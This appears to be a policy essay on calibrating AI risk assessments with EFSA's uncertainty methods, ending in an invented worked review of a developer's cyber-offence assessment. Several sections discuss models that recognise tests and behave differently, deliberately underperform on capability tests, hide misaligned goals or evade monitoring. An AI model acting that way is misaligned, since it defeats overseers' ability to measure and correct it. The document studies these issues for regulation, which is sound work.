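EFSA's assessors can skip the uncertainties that a standard procedure already covers. AI developers have no procedure that anyone has calibrated in EFSA's sense, so nearly every uncertainty in their assessments is non-standard and needs its own evaluation.

Calibrating one would require its designers to define what it should achieve and estimate how often it succeeds. For a set of tests meant to show that a model is below a certain level of hacking ability, the objective could be that, for at least 95% of the models that pass, skilled outsiders with six months and permission to retrain the model cannot raise it above that level. This is a better measure than actual cyberattacks because somebody can check it for every model.

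If the procedure failed for 5% of models, the chance of 59 models in a row passing the later check would be only about 5% (0.95⁵⁹). A run of 59 passes would therefore be fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Ten developers that each released four models a year would need about 18 months to release 59 models, and by then they would probably have replaced the tests. A developer's successive models also resemble each other, so 59 models provide less evidence than 59 independent trials.

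Researchers could get results sooner with *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work on models with hidden objectives and on deception that persisted through safety training. If researchers hid a dangerous skill in 20 models and the procedure detected it in 18, their first estimate of the procedure's miss rate would be 10%. Food laboratories do something similar when they add a known amount of a contaminant to a clean sample. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training, in which case the estimate would be too low.

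### Uncertainties without a close counterpart in food

#### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas the amount of contaminant in a sack of rice doesn't change when an inspector opens it. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) say in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often recognise tests. They have developed a way to measure how reliably a model does this and how easily models can recognise a particular test.

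The evidence on how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which changing this awareness altered behaviour, though not always in the same direction. In other experiments, adding or removing explicit reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) puts more weight on work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed such reasoning and less often when they added it.

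Assessors can include this uncertainty in a calculation. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of all test runs, recognises the test in a share *a* of them, and always behaves well when it does. Its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining runs is

> r / (1 − a).

If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, but never in the 60% it recognises as tests, its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining runs is 2.5%. If it recognises 95% of the runs, that rate is 20%. If a model recognises every test, the results give no information about how it behaves at other times.

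Tests with no misbehaviour need the same correction. After 300 clean runs, assessors can be about 95% confident that the rate of misbehaviour is below 1%. If the model recognised 180 of the runs as tests, only 120 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 2.5%.

Estimating *a* is the difficult part. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that the company considers its ways of measuring this imperfect. Anthropic also says models could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, either because humans instruct them to or by their own choice. METR's March review criticised Anthropic for relying on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how models' awareness of being tested affected the results.

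#### Capability gained after release

Unlike a food additive, a released AI model can become more dangerous as people learn to use it better, by finding better instructions or connecting it to other software. Users who can retrain it may also bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed. Anthropic described one Opus 4.6 score, for completing suspicious tasks secretly, as an approximate upper limit, but METR expected that more training could raise it.

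Users can also make more attempts. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give it a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that allows one attempt can therefore be accurate and still badly understate what a patient attacker could do. Assessors could account for this by estimating how much higher the model's score will be a year later, but they would need a record of how much previous models improved after release.

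#### Tests that models outgrow

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of the 40 hacking exercises in a test called Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same year, solved more than half. Once a model can solve nearly all of a test's tasks, the score no longer shows how much more the model could do.

When tests of an AI model become outdated, assessors need other evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. According to METR, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do autonomously was a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities reliably. Food safety tests can also become outdated, but assessors usually have years to replace them.

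### Whether experts can supply the probabilities

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes expert elicitation because the link between a model's abilities and actual harm is too complex to calculate directly. Analysts in the nuclear industry use elicitation for similar reasons. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a small pilot of the approach.

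In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the expected annual loss from each of nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. They first estimated the loss without AI and then how it would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult test tasks.

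The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine considered only one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. Covering all ten factors at five levels of AI ability would have required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the researchers left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

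The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks became harder, which is a problem because regulators care most about very capable models. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

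Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation was only 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some of the experts may therefore have been over-confident, though an expert close to the average can also be wrong.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On average, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total losses than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. When four factors are multiplied together, a tenfold gap can arise if one group's estimate of each factor is only 1.8 times the other's.

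In the humans' results, the average loss was above the 75th percentile of the distribution. This happens when a small probability of very large losses accounts for most of the average. If there is a 90% probability of losing €1 million and a 10% probability of losing €100 million, the expected loss is €10.9 million, although the most likely loss is €1 million. A decision-maker needs the full distribution, because the average alone doesn't show how likely each loss is.

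Murray and colleagues used the simulated experts for all nine scenarios. The AI systems of autumn 2025 increased expected losses in seven scenarios and reduced them in two. The reductions were partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst cases. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative, advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and hope that other experts will dispute particular figures.

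Experts can therefore supply probabilities, but the study doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. It measured how much the experts agreed with each other, and they could all be wrong.

#### The record of forecasts

One way to judge the experts is by how well people have forecast AI progress, though that record has obvious weaknesses. In its May review, METR noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. In March, METR had also criticised Anthropic for making few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Such predictions would have been easy to check within weeks.

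METR's forecasts can be vague too. In May it expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months". Nobody can score this forecast without knowing how to measure robustness and how large an increase counts as substantial.

Language models have a somewhat better record. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies panels of simulated experts, cites research in which they came close to the accuracy of human crowds on questions with known outcomes. They could give a regulator a cheap second opinion. But skill on questions with known outcomes may not carry over to catastrophes that have never happened, and it would be unwise to rely on a developer's model to estimate the danger from that same model. (Anthropic's August report includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude.)

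### Numbers or structured argument

A regulator needs numerical probabilities to combine risks across an industry. If each of ten developers has a 0.1% probability of causing a certain disaster in a year, and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is about 1%. If each has a 5% probability, the probability of at least one disaster is about 40%. All ten might describe their risk as "low" in either case.

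Numerical estimates also let reviewers see how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Murray and colleagues point out that developers usually test for a dangerous ability and add safeguards if they find it, without estimating how much risk remains. With numbers, reviewers could also check whether METR and Anthropic, which both called the sabotage risk "very low", had similar probabilities in mind.

The opposing case is that the most serious errors are in the argument, and that reviewers can find them without any numbers if the argument is structured. Anthropic divided its case on sabotage into eight ways in which a model might cause harm and four general claims, so METR could say precisely where the case was weak. METR found significant problems in the reasoning about three of the eight, and identified a missing assumption about how other AI companies use Claude. A probability would not have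 helped METR find these problems, and it might have distracted reviewers into arguing about whether the figure should be 1% or 2% while overlooking the missing assumption.

This is a good reason to require a structured argument, which lets reviewers see which claims matter, but they still need numbers to judge how much an uncertain claim affects the overall risk. METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, yet agreed that the overall risk was very low. These judgements are compatible if a catastrophe also requires other unlikely things to happen. Suppose it requires the model to have dangerous goals, hide them from testers and evade monitoring. If having dangerous goals and evading monitoring each have a probability of at most 5%, the probability of all three is at most 5%, even if the model could certainly hide its goals. If those two are independent,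 it is at most 0.25%.

The objection is stronger for the probability of a catastrophe, for which there may be no relevant record. EFSA already allows assessors to report a probability as unknown. A regulator could require probabilities for narrower questions, such as whether outsiders will raise a model's test score above a stated level within six months. For the catastrophe, it could accept "unknown" if the developer explains why it can't estimate the probability.

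### Gaming the analysis

A developer that must publish a probability has reasons to make it small. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and argued that the industry's culture mattered more than specific rules. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that culture is essential and says that people determined to game a rule will always find a way. This is probably true, but some kinds of gaming are easier to detect than others.

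| What a developer could do | Example | What a reviewer could require |
|---|---|---|
| Understate the probability | Report 0.5% when its experts believe 5% | Each expert's original judgement, in confidence |
| Move an awkward item to the unquantified list | Report 1%, "assuming that testers brought out the model's full ability" | A probability that the assumption is true |
| Narrow the question | Count only attacks in the first month | Agreement on the wording before the work starts |
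| Leave out a pessimist | Eight experts say 1% and a ninth says 20%, so dropping the ninth lowers the average from 3.1% to 1% | A list of everyone consulted, with reasons for any exclusion |

Moving an item to the unquantified list is the easiest change to defend, because EFSA's assessors may do the same and must not say how much such an item matters. But suppose the assumption in the table has only an 80% probability of being true, and the probability of harm is 1% if it is true. The overall probability of harm could then be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8%, if harm is certain when the assumption is false.

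The AI Office could discourage this by treating any unquantified assumption as false until the developer gave a probability for it. Developers would then have a strong reason to quantify their assumptions, but also a reason to invent a confident figure such as 99%, so the reviewers would have to ask for the evidence behind the figure.

If experts write down their probabilities and reasons before they discuss them, a later investigator can see whether the published figure reflects what they believed. But people who know that a regulator may read their notes will write more cautiously, and they can have their frank discussions off the record.

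A second group of experts could also repeat the elicitation with the same evidence. If the developer's group says 1% and the second says 15%, the AI Office knows which estimate to examine. This takes a lot of work, since even the study by Murray and colleagues, with nine experts and one scenario, needed two rounds of estimates and a workshop. The AI Office could limit the work by choosing a few assessments at random, so that no developer knew beforehand which would get a second opinion. The second group would still miss anything missing from the evidence, such as the transcripts Anthropic overlooked.

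The AI Office could also score developers' probabilities against what later happened. Under the squared-error rule, a developer that believes the probability of an event is 5% but reports 0.5% raises its expected penalty by only (0.05 − 0.005)² = 0.002. An early release is likely to be worth far more commercially than any sanction based on such a small difference.

Scoring also needs many outcomes. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 events a 5% probability when the true probability is 15%. There is an 18% chance that at most one will happen, which would make the developer look well calibrated. The problem is much worse for catastrophes. Even if each of 100 models had a 1% probability of causing one, there would be a 37% chance of no catastrophe, so a developer that had claimed 0.1% could easily seem to have been right.

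Scores are more useful for frequent, checkable events, such as outsiders bypassing a safeguard within three months or raising a test score above a stated level. If a developer repeatedly gives such events a 5% probability and a third of them happen, either its judgement is poor or it isn't reporting that judgement honestly. The AI Office would then have good reason to distrust the developer's estimates of catastrophes, which it could not check directly.

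## A worked review of a developer's risk assessment

The developer, its model, the test results and the experts' judgements in the following case are all invented. The case assumes that the AI Office has adopted EFSA's rule for systemic-risk assessments. One of its reviewers has received a Model Report and has to decide whether to send it back.

The developer tested how well its new model can carry out cyberattacks without human help. The developer considers the risk unacceptable once a model can complete half of the 400 tasks in its test. The new model completed 120, or 30%. The developer concludes that the model "is below our threshold for cyber offence, and the remaining risk is low".

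### Step 1: Rewrite the claim

The developer has made two claims, one about what the model can do and one about harm. The reviewer sets aside the claim about harm and will ask for a separate estimate.

The claim about ability has gaps too. The developer gives no period, doesn't say who is using the model, and relies on its own test tasks, whereas the AI Office cares about real attacks. The reviewer chooses a period of six months, because developers generally have to update these reports that often. For the users, she borrows a definition from the Code's glossary, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It describes attackers comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Her question is:

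> Between 1 March and 31 August 2027, will any group of up to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending no more than €1 million, be able to get the model to complete at least half of a set of 400 tasks that independent investigators have reconstructed from real attacks?

The developer is in effect claiming that the answer is no. In principle, a study could answer the question by giving the model to hundreds of such groups and recording the best score any of them achieved in the six months. The question leaves out government hackers with larger budgets, so the reviewer has to say that her conclusion does not cover them.

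The developer also chose the 50% threshold itself, so the AI Office should explicitly accept it or propose another figure before the review continues. Even a developer that starts from a published template, such as METR's *safety security framework*, can't assume that a regulator will agree with it, because nobody has reviewed that template for legal compliance with the Code.

### Step 2: Find the missing uncertainties

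The developer lists three sources of uncertainty. It gives a margin of error for the test score, admits that markers may have made mistakes, and mentions that the model may have deliberately underperformed, a possibility it calls "minor". The reviewer goes through EFSA's lists of uncertainties about inputs and methods and finds five more. She then makes a table, as Benford and colleagues recommend, to show which uncertainties the calculation includes and which the assessors still have to add.

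| Source of uncertainty | Did the developer list it? | Where the reviewer deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance differences between one set of tasks and another | Yes | Step 3, with the test tasks |
| Test tasks that differ from real attacks | No | Step 3, with the test tasks |
| Testers who used weaker instructions or software than attackers would | No | Step 3, with understated ability |
| One attempt at each task, where attackers could make many | No | Step 3, with understated ability |
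| Upgrades and better tools after release | No | Step 3, with later improvements |
| Mistakes in marking | Yes | Step 4 |
| How the separate effects combine | No | Step 4 |
| Deliberate underperformance by the model | Yes, as "minor" | Step 5 |

The margin of error, about 4.5 percentage points either way, covers only the chance variation in which 400 tasks the developer chose, so a score 20 points below the threshold is less reassuring than it seems.

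### Step 3: Put bounds on the ways to be wrong

The reviewer groups the main uncertainties into three ways the developer's claim could be false. The tests may have understated the model's ability, the test tasks may misrepresent real attacks, or later improvements may take the model over the threshold.

If she asked experts how probable it is that each problem alone raises the figure from 30% to 50%, she would miss smaller errors that add up. If three problems each raised the figure by 7 percentage points, the true figure would be 51%, but no expert would have counted any of them as a failure.

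She therefore divides the 20-point gap among the three problems and asks how probable it is that each exceeds its share. The experts judge that:

- The probability that the tests understated the model's ability by more than 7 points is below 10%.
- The probability that the model does more than 5 points better on real attacks than on the test tasks is below 5%.
- The probability that later improvements add more than 7 points is below 10%.

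If every problem stays within its share, the model completes at most 30 + 7 + 5 + 7 = 49% of the real tasks, so the claim can be false only if at least one problem exceeds its share. By the addition rule for probability bounds, the probability of that happening is below 10% + 5% + 10% = 25%, so the claim is at least 75% likely to be true.

If the three problems were independent, the figure would be 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%. The reviewer has no evidence that they are, and assuming it would raise the figure by only two percentage points, so she keeps the 75%.

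#### When the experts disagree

Each figure above is the highest that any expert gave. Three testing specialists judged how likely it was that the tests understated the model's ability by more than 7 points. Their upper limits on that probability were 4%, 6% and 10%. For later improvements, three forecasters gave limits of 5%, 7% and 10%. Everyone agreed on 5% for the test tasks.

EFSA's experts faced the same problem in *Risks for animal and human health related to the presence of polychlorinated naphthalenes (PCNs) in feed and food*, an assessment of a group of industrial pollutants. Three experts on exposure and three on toxicology gave different judgements, and the assessors repeated the calculation for every combination, because disagreement between experts is part of the scientific uncertainty. In the invented case, the nine combinations give totals from 14% to 25%. The reviewer uses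 25% and reports the spread. A decision-maker who needs 90% certainty can see from the spread that even the most optimistic pair of experts supports only 86%.

#### Why the answer is not "likely"

The label "likely (66–90%)" would misreport the result, although 75% falls in that range on EFSA's scale and the developer would probably be happy with the label. The experts' judgements allow any probability from 75% to 100% that the claim is true. To justify the label's upper limit of 90%, the experts would have to believe there is at least a 10% probability that the claim is false, and none of them said so.

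The difference at the upper end matters to a decision-maker who requires 90%. She might refuse the claim if it is reported as "likely (66–90%)", because that range falls short of her requirement. If it is reported as "at least 75%", the developer has not yet shown enough, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence. The reviewer should write "at least 75%" without a verbal label, because EFSA's scale has no term for 75–100%.

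### Step 4: Add what the calculation left out

The calculation assumes that the three effects add up, but they may multiply. If better testing raises the score from 30% to 37%, it raises it by a factor of 37/30. A later improvement might raise the new figure by a similar factor instead of adding another 7 points. With all three problems exactly at their limits, the result would be

> 30% × 37/30 × 35/30 × 37/30 ≈ 53%.

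The model would then be over the threshold even though none of the three problems had exceeded its share. The experts consider this improbable because it would also require all three to be close to their limits at once. Markers could cause a similar effect by wrongly rejecting many successful attacks.

The reviewer also asks the experts how probable it is that multiplication and marking together make the claim false even though every problem stays within its share. They answer below 5%. Benford and colleagues accept a less formal elicitation when the additional uncertainties are small compared with those already in the calculation, so a short discussion is enough. The reviewer asks for a separate probability rather than an adjustment to the 75% because the 75% might anchor the experts.

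The total is now 30%, and the claim holds with a probability of at least 70%.

### Step 5: Correct the "minor" entry

The developer wrote: "We could not determine whether the model deliberately performed below its ability. Any effect is minor." EFSA does not let assessors judge the size of an effect they could not quantify, so the reviewer asks what "minor" is based on.

Suppose the developer had retrained a copy of the model on solved tasks, and its score on the remaining tasks had risen by only 2 points. That would be some evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming by much. The testing specialists could then include this underperformance in their bound on understated ability, and the reviewer could delete the entry.

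In this case the developer has no such evidence, and the specialists say that their 10% does not cover deliberate underperformance. The entry stays, but the developer has to rewrite it:

> The model may have recognised the cyber tests and deliberately underperformed, which would make its score too low. We could not include this in our probability because we have not tried to bring out abilities the model might withhold, so we assumed it withheld none. Retraining a copy of the model on solved tasks would help test that assumption.

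The claim's probability of at least 70% is also conditional on the model not having deliberately underperformed. If the experts judged this assumption to be at least 90% probable, the unconditional probability would be at least 0.90 × 70% = 63%. If they cannot judge how probable the assumption is, the tests provide no lower limit on the unconditional probability.

### Step 6: Ask for the evidence that matters

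Before the report arrived, the AI Office had decided to require a probability of at least 90%. The three original bounds must therefore total at most 10%, or slightly less if the reviewer leaves room for the additional uncertainties from step 4.

Better evidence about the test tasks would not be enough to achieve this. Even if it reduced that bound from 5% to zero, the other two bounds, at 10% each, would still total 20%. Eliminating only one of the 10% bounds would leave 15%. The reviewer therefore has to reduce both of them, and she starts with the one that is easier to reduce.

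#### Later improvements

The forecasters attribute most of their 10% to upgrades by the developer. They give those upgrades less than a 6% chance of producing a gain of more than 7 points, and they give tools and techniques from other people less than a 4% chance.

If a developer deliberately changes its model in a way that materially undermines the case for the model's safety, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the developer to complete a new assessment and update its report before releasing the changed version. The reviewer can therefore limit her question to the version released on 1 March, which lowers the bound to 4%.

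A developer could narrow a question in the same way to make its result look better. The change is legitimate here because a later assessment covers what the question now leaves out. But the developer could avoid that assessment by releasing ten small upgrades, each too minor to require a new report, that together add 10 points. The reviewer should ask the developer to add up the gains from successive upgrades when it decides whether a new report is due.

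As further evidence, the developer notes that none of its eight earlier models gained more than 7 points in the six months after release. Eight models are too few to support a limit of 4% on their own. Even if 31% of models gained more than 7 points, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eight (0.69⁸). To support the 4% limit from the record alone, the reviewer would need about 74 models without such a gain.

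#### Understated ability

The reviewer needs a new test to reduce this bound. She asks for an independent team, with resources similar to those of the attackers in her question, to try to raise the model's score. The Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, suggests techniques including more computing time for each task, better supporting software, retraining and improved instructions.

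The value of the test depends on how good the team is. The experts currently put the probability that the model has more than 7 points of undiscovered ability below 10%. Suppose the team would have a 75% chance of finding such ability if it existed. If the team finds none, the probability falls to

> 0.10 × 0.25 / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%.

If the team had only a 50% chance of finding the ability, the probability would fall to 5.3%, which is still too high. The reviewer should therefore ask for evidence of the team's skill, such as how often it has found abilities that researchers hid in other models.

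In the same test, she can also have the team work on tasks reconstructed from real attacks as well as on the developer's tasks. The results will show whether the two kinds differ, and whether the effects of better testing and more realistic tasks add or multiply. If retraining reveals deliberate underperformance, the experts can include it in their bound and remove the assumption from step 5.

| Way to be wrong | Bound now | What would reduce it | Bound needed |
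|---|---|---|---|
| Tests understated the model's ability | 10% | An independent team tries to raise the score | 3% |
| Test tasks misrepresent real attacks | 5% | The same team also uses tasks from real attacks | 2% |
| Later improvements | 10% | The question covers only the version released on 1 March | 4% |
| Additional uncertainties | 5% | The team's results show how some of the effects combine | 1% |
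| **Total** | **30%** | | **10%** |

The figures in the last column are for the reviewer's planning, and she should not show them to the experts. An expert who knows that 3% would allow the release may be more inclined to give that figure. The new test could also weaken the developer's case. If the team raises the score to 42%, the model is only 8 points below the threshold, before allowing for the other problems.

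#### A simulation instead of new evidence

The developer might object that it can reach 90% without another test by replacing the bounds with a simulation. Suppose the three effects are independent and each follows an exponential distribution, in which larger effects are steadily rarer. If the experts' limits of 10%, 5% and 10% are exact, the probability that the effects add up to 20 points or more is only about 2%. The developer could then claim 98% certainty without changing any of the experts' judgements.

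The reviewer should ask what evidence supports this distribution. Part of the 10% for understated ability might be the chance that attackers know a technique worth 25 points, which would take the model over the threshold by itself. A distribution in which large effects become steadily rarer would give that technique far too little probability. The bounds hold whether ability rises gradually or in leaps. A simulation would be worth considering if the developer could show, perhaps from its earlier models, that leaps of this size do not happen.

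### What the review cannot detect

The arithmetic works only if the reviewer has found every way the claim could be false. Suppose attackers combine the model with another company's model that also completes 30% of the tasks. If the two models' successes are independent, together they will complete 1 − 0.70² = 51% of the tasks, which is over the threshold. If none of the experts thought of this, the total probability of the problems they identified would still be 30%, and nothing in the calculation would look wrong. If this fourth problem had a probability of 15%, the guaranteed minimum probability that the developer's claim is true would be 55% instead of 70%.

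The reviewer can ask people from other fields to look for missing problems, but she can't prove that they have found them all.

She also can't tell from the numbers whether the experts believe them. An expert who thinks a problem has a 20% probability can write "below 5%", and the bounds will still add up. The safeguards described earlier, such as confidential records of each expert's first judgement and a second group of experts, would make such misreporting harder.

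The review also does not show whether the remaining risk is low, because attackers can do serious damage with a model that completes 30% of the tasks, while a model that completes 60% may never cause any. The assessment needs a separate question about the probability of harm.

### The request for revision

The AI Office could already ask for some of what the reviewer needs, such as more samples from the tests. According to the European Commission, the Code also requires developers to describe in their reports, in general terms, how they intend to develop the model over the next six months. The demand for an overall probability depends on the assumption that the EU has adopted EFSA's rule.

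The reviewer would send the developer the following request:

> We cannot yet accept your conclusion that the model is below the threshold for cyber offence. On the present evidence, our experts think this is at least 70% likely to be true, assuming the model did not deliberately underperform in your tests. We require at least 90%. Please revise your report as follows. (1) Replace the claim with the enclosed question, which covers the version released on 1 March. If you disagree with the wording, tell us before any new testing begins. (2) Add the five sources of uncertainty that we found, and mark which of them your own probability includes. (3) Replace the entry that describes deliberate underperformance as "minor" with the enclosed text, or send us your evidence that it is minor. (4) Give an independent team at least 20 working days to raise the model's score, on your tasks and on tasks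 from real attacks. The team may retrain the model. Send us all its results, including any that count against your conclusion. (5) Send us 200 random samples of inputs and outputs from the original test, with the marks you gave them. (6) List the upgrades you plan for the next six months, and tell us what total gain in the score would lead you to submit a new report. (7) Replace "the remaining risk is low" with a probability of a specified harm. If you cannot give one, write "unknown" and explain why. (8) Name everyone whose judgement you used, and send us each person's original probabilities in confidence.

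A reviewer could use this checklist for other risk assessments:

- Could a study settle the claim, at least in principle?
- Does the question specify a period, a group of users and a measurable threshold?
- Has the regulator accepted that threshold?
- Did the developer look for weaknesses in its methods as well as its data?
- Could several small errors together make the claim false?
- Does the result depend on an assumption of independence or on the shape of a distribution?
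- Does each verbal label match the whole range of probabilities?
- Has the developer described the size of anything that it says it could not quantify?
- Did the regulator decide how much certainty it needed before it saw the result?
- Has someone outside the original group looked for another way in which the claim could be false?
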